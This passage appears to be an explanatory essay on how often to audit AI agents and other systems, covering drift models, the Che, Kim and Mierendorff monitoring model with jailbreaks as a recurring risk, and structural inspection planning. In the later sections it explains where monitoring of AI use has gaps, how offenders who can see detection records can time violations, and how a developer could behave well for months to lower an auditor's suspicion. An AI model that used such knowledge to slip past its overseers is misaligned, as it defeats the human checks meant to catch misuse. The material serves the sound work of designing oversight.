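| 20 | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| 40 | 25 | 400 | 425 |

Auditing twice or half as often as is optimal adds only 25% to the cost. An interval r times the best one costs (r + 1/r)/2 times the minimum, whatever the values of c, κ and q. An interval 30% too long or too short therefore adds less than 7%, but one that is off by a factor of four more than doubles the cost.

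The square root makes the formula even less sensitive to errors, since a fourfold error in the drift rate produces only a twofold error in the interval. Zara's weekly movement is estimated at 0.086, with a 95% range of 0.041 to 0.180. If the true figure were at either end of that range, a firm that used the estimate would choose an interval wrong by a factor of about 2.1 and pay about 29% more than necessary. The firm cannot tell from the same data whether evidence goes stale after one week or 21, but it can use them to choose a reasonable interval if the drift model is right.

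Zhang and Esposito's full formula includes sampling error. For an agent like Zara, with 200 recordings every fortnight, including it would shorten the best interval by only about 3%. The full formula is still needed to choose the batch size, because if every batch gave an exact measurement, the cheapest choice would be to audit a single recording each time.

Zara's reviewers took about seven days to sign off half of a batch, so the firm's information was always older than the batch dates suggest. In the simple model, a one-week delay adds κq (20 in the example) to the weekly cost but does not change the best interval, so the firm should pay up to 20 a week to get its results a week earlier. *Optimization of checking interval and adjustment limit for random-walking process* (2013) includes such delays in a similar calculation for manufacturing.

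Zhang and Esposito do not compute a best interval for Zara because they observe neither the full cost of a batch nor the loss weight, κ. But one can work out the κ that would justify the firm's two-week schedule. The firm paid its reviewers $7,806 a month, or about $3,600 every two weeks. If that were the whole cost of a batch, a two-week interval would be best when κ is about $243,000. An estimate that is wrong by 0.2 standard deviations would then cost the firm about $9,700 a week, or between 11 and 30 cents per interview. A manager can judge whether that loss is plausible more easily than whether κ is. If the true loss were a quarter as large, a four-week interval would be best.

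Zhang and Esposito trace the idea to Acheson Duncan, who worked out the economics of control charts in 1956. Factories use these charts to plot samples of their output and spot when a machine has gone wrong. Goel, Jain and Wu (1968), in *An Algorithm for the Determination of the Economic Design of X-Charts*, took an explicit equation for the sampling interval from Duncan's model. However, Duncan considered a process that jumps, not one that drifts. *Control charts*, a later paper on random shifts, describes his model as the simplest case, in which every shift has the same size.

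A simplified version of the jump problem gives almost the same formula. Suppose a fault appears with a small probability p each week and costs L a week until the next audit, which always finds it and leads to a repair. The average fault lasts about half an interval, so the expected loss is pLh/2 a week and the best interval is √(2c/(pL)). With c = 1,000, p = 0.02 and L = 1,000, the best interval is again 10 weeks.

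### Why the firm can set the dates in advance

The formula gives a single interval, which stays the same regardless of the audit results. Under the drift model's assumptions, an adaptive schedule would do no better.

This is because the rule for updating the variance does not use the batch's score. If the variance has grown to 0.018 and a batch has a sampling variance of 0.004, the new variance is 1/(1/0.018 + 1/0.004), or about 0.003. A bad score lowers the firm's estimate of the agent's reliability and should lead to more repairs, but the firm is exactly as sure of the new estimate as it would have been after a good score. The benefit of the next audit depends only on the firm's uncertainty, so the result gives no reason to move the date.

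*Optimal control of measurement subsystems* (Meier, Peschon and Dressler, 1967) gives the classic proof. An earlier version is in a report to NASA, *Research on the Design of Adaptive Control Systems* (Peschon, Dressler and colleagues, 1966). The proof concerns a controller that steers a system and also chooses when and how to measure it. It assumes that the system and its measurements are linear, all the noise is Gaussian (it follows a bell curve), and the loss is quadratic, so an error twice as large adds four times as much loss. The cost of measuring is added separately. Under these conditions, the best measurement policy is "open loop", meaning that the controller can work out all the measurement dates before taking the first measurement.

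The proof also covers a limited number of measurements. In a short example, Peschon and colleagues allow exactly two. If nothing disturbs the system after the start, the best times to measure are the first two steps, because what the controller learns early stays useful. If a new random disturbance arrives at every step, the best times are the first and third. An auditor who can run only two audits of a drifting model should likewise space them out.

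The proof also doesn't require the best possible repairs. A controller that follows a worse linear rule can still calculate its measurement dates in advance, as long as the calculation uses that rule.

In *Optimal Measurement Strategies for Linear Stochastic Systems*, Athans (1971) extended the approach to choosing among several sensors with different costs, such as instruments on a spacecraft that share one radio link. The sequence of sensors can again be computed beforehand because it depends only on the statistics of the noise and the system. Athans adds that in nonlinear systems the uncertainty depends on the estimates, so the schedule must be recalculated as results arrive.

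A schedule set in advance can have unequal intervals. Zara's weekly volume nearly doubled between March and September. If the loss from a given error doubles with volume, a 10-week interval should shrink to about seven weeks. A firm that expects this growth can plan the shorter intervals in advance.

### When results should move the date

Sudden jumps violate the Gaussian condition. Suppose an agent either stays where it was or, with probability 0.1, drops by 0.4, and that a small batch measures it with a standard error of 0.15. If the batch shows no change, the probability that the agent has dropped is only 0.003, and the firm can wait. If the batch shows a change of −0.3, the probability is about 0.40 and the variance of the firm's estimate is about 75 times as large, so the firm should run another batch soon. The same applies to faults that switch on and off.

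This matters for Zara because its index seems to have moved in steps. But two of the three steps occurred around releases, and the firm knew the release dates. Zhang and Esposito suggest routinely running a batch after each release. This would catch many of the steps without an adaptive rule, and the batches scheduled at fixed intervals would be left to catch the unannounced ones.

The audit date should also depend on audit results if errors do more harm when the agent is performing badly. Zhang and Esposito assume that failures fall more and more slowly as reliability improves, which makes κ larger for an unreliable agent, but they hold κ constant for simplicity. If failures rise exponentially as reliability falls, κ is proportional to the failure rate. Zara's critical failure rate rose from 2.8% to 6.3%, which would multiply κ by 2.25 and shorten the best interval by a third. A firm that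 audits every 10 weeks at the lower rate should audit about every 7 weeks at the higher one.

A third difficulty is that firms seldom know the drift rate. They learn about it from the audits. A run of similar results suggests slow drift and a longer interval, while large movements suggest a shorter one. *Determining the most appropriate sampling interval for a Shewhart X-chart* (1986), a thesis based on Duncan's model, proposes a procedure that changes the sampling interval in response to the rate of disturbances. The gain from adjusting the interval may be modest, since an interval wrong by a factor of two raises the cost by only 25%. Re-estimating the drift rate every few months should capture most of that gain.

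When repairs cost money, the next audit date also depends on the last result. Economists have studied a similar problem in firms that must pay to find out whether their prices are still right. *Monetary Shocks in Models with Inattentive Producers* (Alvarez, Lippi and Paciello, 2015) cites earlier models with a cost of observation in which firms check at constant intervals. In *Optimal price setting with observation and menu costs*, Alvarez, Lippi and Paciello explain that when changing a price has its own cost, the firm decides after each review both whether to change the price and when to review it next. A small error may not be worth correcting, but a little more drift could change that, so a firm that leaves the error in place has reason to look again sooner than if the price had been exactly right. An AI firm that leaves a minor fault unrepaired likewise has reason to audit again sooner.

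A fixed interval with an extra batch after each release still seems sensible for Zara. The linear-Gaussian model describes the agent only roughly, but the firm has too few batches to estimate a more complicated rule reliably, and moderate errors in the interval do little harm.

### Audits that no repair can follow

The interval formula assumes that the firm can respond to an audit's findings with repairs, which can be any change to the agent, including withdrawing it. If the firm would make the same repairs whatever the audit found, the audit has no gross value, because in Zhang and Esposito's model the agent is then equally reliable with or without it.

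More repair capacity does not always make audits more valuable. Zhang and Esposito give an example in which exactly one of two components has a fault. The two are equally likely to be faulty, the fault costs 10, and a repair costs 1.

| Repairs the firm can make | Net gain without an audit | Net gain with an audit | Value of the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Two | 8 | 9 | 1 |

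If the firm can make only one repair, it can use the audit to choose which component to fix. If it can make two, it can remove the fault without an audit by repairing both components, so the audit saves only one unnecessary repair.

Limited repair capacity also affects when to audit. If the last audit found more faults than engineers can repair in two months, another audit next week can only change the order of repairs. The firm should wait until the backlog is shorter, unless the audit might reveal a fault serious enough to repair first.

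Zara's record suggests that the firm lacked repairs more than information. New findings arrived every fortnight, but the firm changed the production agent only three times, on 12 April, 16 July and 29 July. Nine batches fell between the first two releases, and the last came too late for reviewers to finish it before 16 July. If those releases were the only possible response, most of the nine batches contributed little. By Zhang and Esposito's drift estimate, the latest batch gets about 80% of the weight in the firm's view of the agent's current state, so one batch in late June would have informed the July release nearly as well as the whole series.

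That calculation may undervalue the other batches, because findings could have guided the engineers' work between releases. Zhang and Esposito looked for evidence of this and found little. No entry in the change log cites an audit finding, and engineers' changes were no more common in the week after a batch than expected by chance. But the timing test was weak, detecting the connection only 37% of the time in simulations where every change followed a finding after a delay of up to three weeks.

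The clearest opportunity to use the findings came before release. Reviewers also scored a test version of the agent, and their average overall impression fell from 8.5 out of 10 in mid-May to 2.9 in the week of 29 June. The fault never reached candidates, though the record does not show whether the scores played a part in that. A firm can respond to such a result by delaying the release, even if its engineers have no time for repairs.

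Firms with few releases should therefore plan audits around release dates. They should audit the production agent early enough before each release for reviewers to finish and engineers to act on the findings. For Zara, that means well over a week ahead, since reviewers needed about seven days to complete even half a batch.

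## A hidden risk that comes and goes: static, greedy and optimal monitoring

In the drift model for Zara, the result of one audit gave no reason to move the next, but it can when a risk switches on and off. For example, a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, may circulate among users for some months and then stop working. An auditor who has just caught someone using one has good reason to keep looking. Even so, Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026), in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, prove that a greedy rule, which responds to its findings, costs exactly as much in the long run as a rule that ignores them. A plan that looks further ahead can do better, but only if monitoring is neither very cheap nor very expensive.

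The model covers any hidden danger that comes and goes. Che and colleagues' examples are a tax-evasion scheme that spreads until regulators close the loophole and a software flaw that criminals exploit until someone patches it.

### How the belief moves

The environment is in one of two hidden states, high risk or low risk. It switches from low to high at rate ρL and from high to low at rate ρH. In the high-risk state, people get opportunities to commit a violation at rate λ and take each one with probability x, so violations occur at rate λx. No violations occur in the low-risk state.

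The auditor chooses a monitoring intensity y between 0 and 1, which costs c·y per unit of time. For an AI provider, y could be the share of conversations that staff review. The auditor catches and stops each violation with probability y, and each one that gets through costs 1.

The auditor's belief p is the probability that the state is high-risk. Since violations happen only in that state, a detection raises p to 1 at once. Between detections the belief changes at the rate

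dp/dt = ρL(1 − p) − ρH·p − p(1 − p)λxy

The first two terms account for the chance that the risk has switched on or off. The third term represents what the auditor learns from finding nothing, and it is larger when the auditor looks harder. It is zero when y is zero, because finding nothing is uninformative if nobody checked.

Without monitoring, the belief drifts to its long-run average, π₀ = ρL/(ρL + ρH). With full monitoring and no detections, it falls towards a lower limit, π₁, which is above zero because the risk may have returned since the last check.

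This section uses one example throughout, with time measured in months. Both switching rates are 0.1, the violation rate λx is 1, and full monitoring costs 0.4 a month. With these values, each state lasts ten months on average, π₀ is 0.5, and π₁ is about 0.09.

Older models of this kind, called bandit models, usually assume that the hidden state never changes. The decision-maker tries an uncertain option until the evidence is bad enough, then abandons it permanently. In *Two-Armed Restless Bandits with Imperfect Information* (Fryer and Harms, 2017), an option improves with use and decays with neglect, as a student's skills do, but the student's hidden type is still fixed. The best strategy in that model is a stopping rule, under which the decision-maker invests first and never resumes after stopping. An auditor who followed such a rule would miss every risk that returned after the last check.

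### Three policies

The static policy ignores the record of detections and relies on the long-run average. It monitors fully at all times if π₀λx is greater than c, and never otherwise. In the example, the expected harm without monitoring is 0.5 a month and monitoring costs 0.4, so the static auditor always monitors fully and loses 0.40 a month. This is the simplest fixed schedule, but it still needs data to estimate π₀, which Che and colleagues assume the auditor knows correctly. A static auditor who wrongly put π₀ at 0.3 would never monitor, and would lose 0.50 a month.

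Under the greedy policy, the auditor keeps updating the belief p but compares only the present expected harm, pλx, with the present cost, c. The auditor monitors fully when p is above c/(λx), which is 0.40 in the example, and not at all when p is below it.

The optimal policy also has a cutoff, but a different calculation sets it. Let V(p) be the expected value of all the harm that monitoring will prevent from now on, discounted and after paying for the monitoring, if the current belief is p. An extra unit of monitoring is then worth

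pλx − c + pλx·[V(1) − V(p) − (1 − p)V′(p)]

The greedy rule considers only the immediate net gain, pλx − c. The rest of the expression is the value of information. Monitoring either produces a detection, which raises the belief to 1, or produces nothing, which lowers the belief slightly. These changes balance on average, so if V were a straight line, the bracket would be zero and the information would have no value. The bracket is positive if V curves upwards, which happens when different beliefs will lead the auditor to act differently later. Monitoring is then worthwhile at some beliefs where pλx − c is negative.

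### Why the greedy rule gains nothing

When the greedy auditor catches a violation, the belief rises to 1 and monitoring runs at full intensity. If the auditor catches no more violations, the belief takes 2.9 months to fall to 0.40. Often it catches another one before then and the belief returns to 1, so a period of full monitoring lasts nearly nine months on average.

Once the belief reaches the cutoff of 0.40, stopping would let it rise until the auditor had to monitor again, while continuing at full intensity would push it below the cutoff, where the auditor should stop. The auditor can avoid endless switching only by monitoring at the intensity that holds the belief at 0.40. The chance that the risk has returned raises the belief by 0.02 a month, and monitoring at intensity y without a detection lowers it by 0.24y, so y must be 0.02/0.24, or about 8%. Che and colleagues call this belief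 freezing. The auditor stays at 8% until the next detection, which takes 30 months on average. The belief is at the cutoff 77% of the time.

The greedy auditor's loss is 0.40 every month, the same as the static auditor's, so using the record of detections brings no saving. Above the cutoff, the greedy auditor monitors fully, for a loss of 0.40 a month. At the cutoff, the expected harm from not monitoring is also 0.40 a month, so any mixture of monitoring and not monitoring gives the same loss. The greedy auditor could do better only at beliefs below 0.40, where not monitoring gives a smaller loss than monitoring. The belief never falls that low, because only monitoring could lower it further and the greedy rule cuts monitoring back at exactly the point where more evidence would start to be useful.

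The equality holds in the long run, but a greedy auditor may still save something at the start. If a thorough audit before release puts the belief at 0.10, the auditor can leave the model alone for seven months while the belief climbs back to 0.40. That saves about 0.8 compared with constant monitoring, equivalent to two months' work. The saving comes only once, because nothing in the greedy rule brings the belief back down to 0.10.

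The model began in a study of policing, *Predictive Enforcement* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2023), which looked at police forces that send officers to predicted crime "hot spots" and so collect most of their data there. According to the 2023 abstract, careless use of such predictions performs "in some cases as poorly as if no data were used". The 2026 version proves that this is true in every case where monitoring is the only source of evidence.

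### What a lower cutoff buys

If the auditor moves the cutoff from 0.40 to 0.30, the intensity that holds the belief steady rises to 0.04/0.21, or about 19%. The belief is then at the cutoff 61% of the time, when the loss is about 0.32 a month, and above it the other 39%, when the loss is 0.40. The average loss is 0.35 a month.

The best cutoff is about 0.22 for an auditor who does not discount the future, and closer to the greedy cutoff of 0.40 for one who discounts it heavily.

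| Policy | Average monitoring | Monthly cost of monitoring | Monthly harm from missed violations | Total | Violations caught per month of full monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 100% | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Greedy, cutoff 0.40 | 29% | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| Cutoff 0.30 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Cutoff 0.22 | 66% | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.65 |

The static auditor monitors too much and the greedy auditor too little, and in this model the two mistakes cost the same. But the greedy auditor misses more than half of all violations, while the static auditor misses none. An organisation that underestimated its losses from a violation would therefore be much better off with the static auditor.

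The lower cutoff helps because the auditor notices sooner that the risk has returned. If a high-risk spell begins while the greedy auditor is monitoring at 8%, the chance of catching at least one violation before the spell ends is 45%. That chance rises to 66% with a cutoff of 0.30 and to 77% with a cutoff of 0.22.

The auditor does not need to find the best cutoff exactly. Any value from 0.15 to 0.30 costs within about 4% of the minimum.

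The last column of the table shows how judging audits by their hit rate can mislead organisations. The greedy rule has the best hit rate because the auditor mostly looks when there is likely to be something to find. In the example, an auditor who switched from the greedy rule to the best cutoff would see the hit rate fall from 0.74 to 0.65, while total losses fell by 15%. Che and colleagues open with New York City's use of data to choose which buildings to inspect for illegal conversions, the splitting of homes into smaller units that can be fire hazards. Inspectors had been issuing orders to vacate in 13% of cases, and with the data they issued them in more than 70%. This was a much better use of inspectors' time, but the hit rate counts only the buildings they visited and leaves out any problems in the buildings they skipped.

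Che and colleagues explain that if an auditor can only switch monitoring fully on or off, the partial intensity at the cutoff is the fraction of time it is on. An intensity of 8% means one short check in about every twelve time slots, 19% means about one in five, and the 33% that goes with a cutoff of 0.22 means one in three. While checks find nothing, the optimal policy is therefore close to a fixed schedule. After a detection, the auditor monitors continuously until enough clean evidence has built up.

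### When planning ahead makes no difference

The central theorem divides the problem into three cases, according to the violation rate λx.

If violations are rare, the optimal cutoff is at or above π₀. The optimal auditor may monitor at first, but stops once the belief settles at π₀. The static and greedy auditors stop too. If violations are frequent, the cutoff is at or below π₁. The belief never stays below the cutoff, so all three auditors monitor fully forever. In both cases the long-run decision does not depend on the data, and planning ahead saves nothing.

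The cutoff lies between π₁ and π₀ only at intermediate rates. At these rates, the belief stays at the cutoff during quiet periods, and the optimal policy has a strictly lower cost than the static and greedy policies.

The same three cases appear if the violation rate stays at 1 and the monthly cost of monitoring varies. The figures below are for an auditor who does not discount.

| Monthly cost of full monitoring | Loss, static and greedy | Best cutoff | Loss at best cutoff | Saving |
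|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.050 | Below π₁, so always monitor | 0.050 | None |
| 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.14 | 0.190 | 5% |
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.22 | 0.338 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.27 | 0.399 | 20% |
| 0.7 | 0.500 | 0.40 | 0.487 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | Above π₀, so never monitor | 0.500 | None |

Planning ahead helps when the cost of monitoring is between about 0.09 and 0.78. It saves the most at 0.5, where the static auditor is indifferent between always monitoring and never monitoring. This makes sense because evidence is most valuable when the decision is closest.

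When full monitoring costs 0.7 a month, the static and greedy auditors don't monitor, because the harm it would prevent averages only 0.5 a month. The patient auditor keeps monitoring at a low level. Each month of this costs more than the harm it prevents that month, but the auditor learns from a detection that the risk is high, and full monitoring is well worth 0.7 a month while the risk stays high.

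Che and colleagues show that constant full monitoring is optimal only if c is below ρL, however frequent violations are in the high-risk state. In the example ρL is 0.1, so if c is 0.4, no violation rate would justify it. This is because when violations are very frequent, a month without one is strong evidence of safety, and the only remaining worry is that the risk has just returned. That happens once every ten months of low risk, so the expected harm from briefly not monitoring is about 0.1 a month. If c is below ρL, full monitoring becomes optimal once λx reaches c(ρL + ρH − c)/(ρL − c).

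Before building anything complicated, an auditor can check whether monitoring costs more than the cost of one missed violation multiplied by the rate at which dangerous spells begin. If it does, constant full monitoring wastes money, and the choice is between partial monitoring and none.

### Complaints as free evidence

In practice, auditors also learn about violations from victims, employees and journalists. Che and colleagues model these passive reports by assuming that the auditor hears about a share w of the violations that monitoring missed. A report comes too late to prevent the harm, but it reveals that the state is high-risk.

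Passive reports can help the greedy auditor because a lack of reports is now evidence about the risk, even when nobody is monitoring. If complaints are frequent enough, a quiet period lowers the belief below the cutoff, where stopping does save money. The static auditor ignores the reports, so it gains nothing from them.

In the example, w has to be above 8.3%, the greedy auditor's monitoring intensity at the cutoff. Below that level, complaints only replace the auditor's own work. If w is 5%, the greedy auditor cuts monitoring at the cutoff from 8.3% to 3.5%, and neither the belief (0.40) nor the loss changes.

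Above that level, the greedy auditor's average loss falls quickly. With w at 20%, the belief can sink as far as 0.29 without any monitoring, and the average loss falls to 0.34. With w at 50%, the loss falls to 0.29. Complaints also narrow the advantage of planning ahead. With w at 20%, the best cutoff would bring the loss down to about 0.32, which is 6% below the greedy rule's loss, compared with 15% without complaints.

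Whether this helps an AI auditor depends on who is harmed. Customers complain when a model gives wrong answers or refuses reasonable requests, so a company can probably audit for those faults greedily. Someone who uses a jailbreak to get help with a crime does not complain, and the victim may never learn that a model was involved. For such misuse, w could easily be below 8%, in which case a lack of complaints is no reason to cut monitoring further.

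### Offenders who respond to monitoring

The violation rate has been constant so far, but people may commit fewer violations if they expect to be caught. In the second half of their study, Che and colleagues let potential offenders choose whether to commit a violation. Each gains b from a violation and incurs a penalty γ if caught, so a violation is worthwhile only if the expected monitoring intensity is below b/γ. With a gain of 3 and a penalty of 10, the threshold is 30%. Offenders know when the state is high-risk because that is when they get opportunities, but they cannot see the auditor's record of detections. Each opportunity goes to a different person from a very large group, so nobody worries about how a violation now will affect monitoring later.

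If the auditor could make a binding promise to monitor at a constant rate slightly above 30%, it would deter everyone at a cost of 0.12 a month. Without a binding promise, the auditor has no reason to keep monitoring once nobody commits violations. When it stops, violations return and increase until monitoring is again just worth its cost.

| Auditor | Probability of taking an opportunity | Auditor's monthly loss |
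|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Greedy | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| Optimal, with little discounting | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Bound by a promise to monitor just over 30% | 0 | 0.12 |

The optimal policy deters more violations because the auditor wants information as well as immediate results, and this partly substitutes for a promise to monitor. Under the greedy policy, offenders take 91% of their opportunities and expect 30% monitoring. If offenders behaved the same way under the optimal policy, the auditor would use a lower cutoff and monitor more than that. Offenders respond by committing fewer violations, which makes monitoring less attractive, until expected monitoring is back at 30% with far fewer violations.

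It is only a partial one. The binding promise costs less than half as much as the best adaptive policy. This is an argument for writing a minimum level of monitoring into a law or contract, even though a level fixed in advance does not adjust to results. The promise must specify how much monitoring there will be but not exactly when, because offenders who knew the timing could wait.

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that heavier penalties should reduce crime. Che and colleagues claim that heavier penalties have no effect on violations under the static and greedy policies, because the auditor responds by monitoring less. This is correct for the static policy, but for the greedy policy it conflicts with their own equilibrium condition, in which the cutoff needed to deter offenders depends on the penalty. In the example, raising the penalty from 7 to 10 reduces the probability of a violation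 under the greedy policy from almost 1 to 0.91, while the auditor's loss stays at 0.40. Under the optimal policy, a heavier penalty reduces both violations and losses.

The deterrence result does not hold for every patient inspector. *Inspection games with long-run inspectors* also describes one long-lived enforcer, a policeman, who faces a large population of short-sighted potential criminals, but it finds that a forward-looking inspector might tolerate more violations than a short-sighted one. Whether looking ahead makes an auditor stricter depends on the details of the game, so a regulator should not assume that it will.

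### Offenders who can see the record

The gain from the optimal policy disappears if offenders have the same data as the auditor, because they can then work out the auditor's belief at every moment and adjust to it. In the example, they take every opportunity when the belief is 0.40, but only half of them when it is 0.80. The belief times the violation probability is 0.40 in both cases, as it is at every belief above the cutoff. The benefit of monitoring therefore always equals its cost. No moment is better for monitoring than another, so the auditor gains nothing by learning more. Che and colleagues prove that all three policies then have the same loss, as long as the monitoring intensity jumps at only finitely many beliefs.

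This is a reason for AI providers to be careful about publishing detections as they happen. Users who share information about suspended accounts can learn much of what the provider knows about current risk. A report that comes out several months late, or gives only annual totals, would reveal less about what the provider currently believes and still let outsiders hold it to account. Until the report comes out, though, outsiders cannot check whether the provider is monitoring at all.

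### Which AI audits fit the model

The best fit is a provider's own review for misuse. The provider can review any share of conversations, and it has many users, each with little influence on its future policy. The risk also comes and goes as people discover new jailbreaks and the provider blocks them.

A full capability assessment fits much less well, because nobody can run 8% of one. This matters because the equality between the greedy and static policies depends on monitoring in very small amounts. Suppose the auditor in the example has to decide once a month whether to monitor fully for the whole month. If the belief is 0.40 and a month's audit finds nothing, the belief falls to 0.23. Under the greedy rule, the auditor then runs no audits for five months while the belief recovers. In those months the expected harm averages 0.33, compared with 0.40 under the static policy. The greedy rule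 does better here because a large audit takes the belief well below the cutoff, even if the auditor didn't mean to explore. A company that runs occasional large audits therefore risks less by using a greedy rule than one that continuously adjusts the share of outputs it reviews.

The model also assumes that a detection is conclusive. A human reviewer who reads an AI model's explanation of how to make a weapon may be close to certain, but an automated classifier will also flag innocent conversations. If full monitoring in the example produced one false alarm every ten months, an alarm would raise the belief from 0.40 to 0.88. With one every two months, the belief would rise only to 0.67. The auditor would then spend more time on full monitoring after false alarms.

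False alarms also take up reviewers' time. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) studies a regulator that uses AI to flag violations but needs people to check them. It finds that when review capacity is scarce, the false positive rate matters as much as the intensity of detection, and that partial investment in AI monitoring can congest the review process instead of deterring violations. So a provider that doubles the share of conversations its classifier scans without hiring more reviewers may learn no more than before.

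In the mathematical model, the high-risk state continues even after the auditor catches a violation, and the auditor can only wait for it to end. An AI provider would normally try to fix the weakness. A greedy rule undervalues lasting repairs, as in the two-period example, so it probably falls even further short of the right amount of monitoring when the provider can patch its AI system.

The auditor also has to know the switching rates and the violation rate. A greedy auditor learns these slowly, because detections come only once every 30 months on average while the belief is at the cutoff. If dangerous spells began to arrive twice as often, the auditor could take years to notice. Anyone applying the model should treat its cutoff as an upper limit and monitor somewhat more, at least until there are enough detections to estimate the rates.

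The assumption about offenders fails completely when the audited party is the developer. A developer is a single large organisation that deals with the same auditor for years. It will notice how the auditor responds to findings and may behave well for several months to lower the auditor's belief. The equations above cannot describe this because they assume that offenders consider only the current opportunity.

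## Inspecting structures and drug factories: how much planning ahead saves

In the hidden-risk example, the best plan cost up to 20% less than the greedy rule. That model had only two states and one kind of check. Inspectors of physical structures have to deal with gradual damage and choose among several kinds of inspection and repair.

### Cracks in a structural component

Morato, Papakonstantinou and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Inspection and Maintenance Planning for Deteriorating Structural Components*, simulated a single component, such as part of a bridge or an offshore platform, over 30 years. The component starts with a crack of unknown size, 1 mm on average. The crack grows under a million load cycles a year, faster as it gets larger, and the component fails when the crack exceeds its thickness of 20 mm. With typical values in their formula, a crack that starts at 1 mm grows to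 only about 1.5 mm in 30 years, while one that starts at 5 mm breaks through in about 23 years. Fewer than one component in a hundred starts with a crack that large.

An inspection detects a crack of d millimetres with probability 1 − e^(−d/8), which is 12% at 1 mm, 46% at 5 mm and 92% at 20 mm. A repair returns the component to its initial condition.

Morato and colleagues compared three kinds of schedule. In the first, the owner inspects at equal intervals. In the second, the owner inspects just before the annual probability of failure reaches a set threshold. In both, the owner repairs a crack as soon as it is detected. The third schedule comes from solving a partially observable decision process, and each year the owner waits, inspects or repairs depending on the full belief about the crack.

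Morato and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the lowest total cost over 30 years, so the threshold rule has some foresight built in, even though, like a greedy rule, it uses only the current risk. A strictly greedy owner would act much less often. If a repair costs 100 and a failure costs 10,000, a repair pays for itself within one year only when the annual failure probability is above 1%, which is more than 30 times the best threshold.

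| Cost of inspection, repair, failure | Never inspect | Best equal interval | Best threshold | Solved plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 100, 10,000 | 225 | 69.2 (every 4 years) | 65.6 (0.03% a year) | 58.4 |
| 1, 50, 1,000 | 22.5 | 17.1 (every 11 years) | 16.7 (0.1% a year) | 12.5 |
| 1, 10, 100 | 2.25 | 2.25 (never) | 2.25 (never) | 2.25 |

In the last row, the best choice is never to inspect, so the whole cost is the expected loss from failure. The first two figures in the "never inspect" column are that loss scaled up to the higher failure costs.

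Equal intervals cost 18% more than the plan in the first setting and 37% more in the second. The threshold rule costs 12% and 34% more. In the second setting, an owner who switched from equal intervals to the plan would save 27%, not the 37% that Morato and colleagues describe as a cost reduction, because the 37% is a percentage of the plan's lower cost.

The percentages also don't show how much the simple schedule achieves. Compared with never inspecting, inspecting every four years in the first setting saves 94% as much as the plan does. In the second setting, inspecting every 11 years saves only 54% as much. When failure is extremely expensive, almost any reasonable schedule prevents most of the loss. The plan matters more when responding costs a lot relative to the harm it prevents.

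### Looking twice before repairing

In the second setting, a repair costs 50 times as much as an inspection, and most detections are of harmless cracks. An inspection of a brand-new component has an 11% chance of detecting something, although only about 6% of components would fail within 30 years if left alone. The best fixed interval is as long as 11 years because, under this repair rule, each inspection costs 1 but leads to repairs that cost 5.6 on average.

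After a detection, the plan is often to inspect again and repair only if the second inspection also detects a crack. For a new component, the chance of two detections in a row is 2.2%, a fifth of the chance of one.

Morato and colleagues applied the same idea to the simple schedules by requiring two consecutive detections before a repair. In simulation, this reduced the cost of the best equal-interval schedule from 16.3 to 14.2 and shortened its interval from 11 years to 5. The cost of the threshold rule fell from 16.4 to 13.3. The equal-interval schedule then cost 14% more than the plan and the threshold rule 7% more, down from 31–32%.

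More than half of the plan's original advantage over the calendar schedule came from responding better to inspection results, which an owner can do without solving an optimization problem. Switching from equal intervals to a threshold accounts for about a quarter of the advantage, and the full plan accounts for the rest.

The threshold rule did no better than the calendar until the repair rule let the owner leave a detected crack unrepaired. If every detection leads to a repair, a component that hasn't been repaired has had only clean inspections, so the owner can work out all its inspection dates in advance. The threshold rule is then a calendar with unequal intervals that restarts after each repair. If the owner can leave a crack unrepaired, detecting one raises the failure probability and brings the next inspection forward, so it becomes useful to adapt the schedule to inspection results.

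A plan computed as if the component would stay in use forever cost 3 to 5% more than the 30-year plan in the first two settings. In the third, it cost 11% more because it included work that would not pay off before the component was retired. An auditor who knows when a developer will withdraw a model should include that date in the plan.

### Choosing between two inspections

A second experiment added a more detailed inspection and a minor repair. The detailed inspection costs 2 instead of 1 and grades damage on five levels. The minor repair costs 10 and undoes two years of deterioration.

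| Schedule | Inspection type | When to repair fully | Cost | Excess over plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 11 years | Basic | Any detection | 16.2 | 32% |
| Every 11 years | Detailed | Worst grade | 18.1 | 47% |
| Threshold | Basic | Any detection | 16.4 | 33% |
| Threshold | Detailed | Worst grade | 15.6 | 26% |
| Threshold | Detailed | High failure probability | 13.9 | 13% |
| Threshold | Detailed | Expected crack above 4 mm | 13.7 | 11% |
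| Solved plan | Both | Depends on belief | 12.3 | – |

The detailed inspection is the worse choice on a fixed calendar but the better one under a threshold. Morato and colleagues attribute the fixed-calendar result to the extra information being too expensive. But the higher price of two inspections adds only about 0.9 to the discounted cost, less than half of the difference. The rest probably comes from the repair rule. The owner repairs only after the worst grade, so some dangerous cracks are left unrepaired and are not inspected again for 11 years.

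The best simple rules set inspection dates with a plain threshold, but they again use the whole belief to decide on repairs. They call for a repair when the expected crack size is above 4 mm, whatever the latest inspection found.

The plan uses both inspection types and sometimes orders a minor repair, but these extra options lowered its cost by less than 2%, from 12.45 to 12.26. An auditor with a good rule for using a basic test may therefore gain little from buying a better test.

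The plans were quick to compute. Although the planning problem had 14,880 states, the fastest solver found a plan cheaper than all the simple schedules within a second in the first experiment and a few seconds in the second, on an ordinary desktop processor. Most of the difficulty lies in building the model. Morato and colleagues had to test several ways of dividing crack sizes into intervals against ten million simulated components before they trusted the failure probabilities.

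The gap can be wider in larger systems. Andriotis and Papakonstantinou simulated ten linked components over 50 years and trained neural networks to choose inspections and repairs for each component separately. The best of their tuned simple rules, which used a failure-probability threshold and prioritized the components most likely to fail, cost about 42% more than the learned policy. Inspections cost more under the learned policy than under any of the three best simple rules, but fewer failures and better-timed repairs more than offset the difference.

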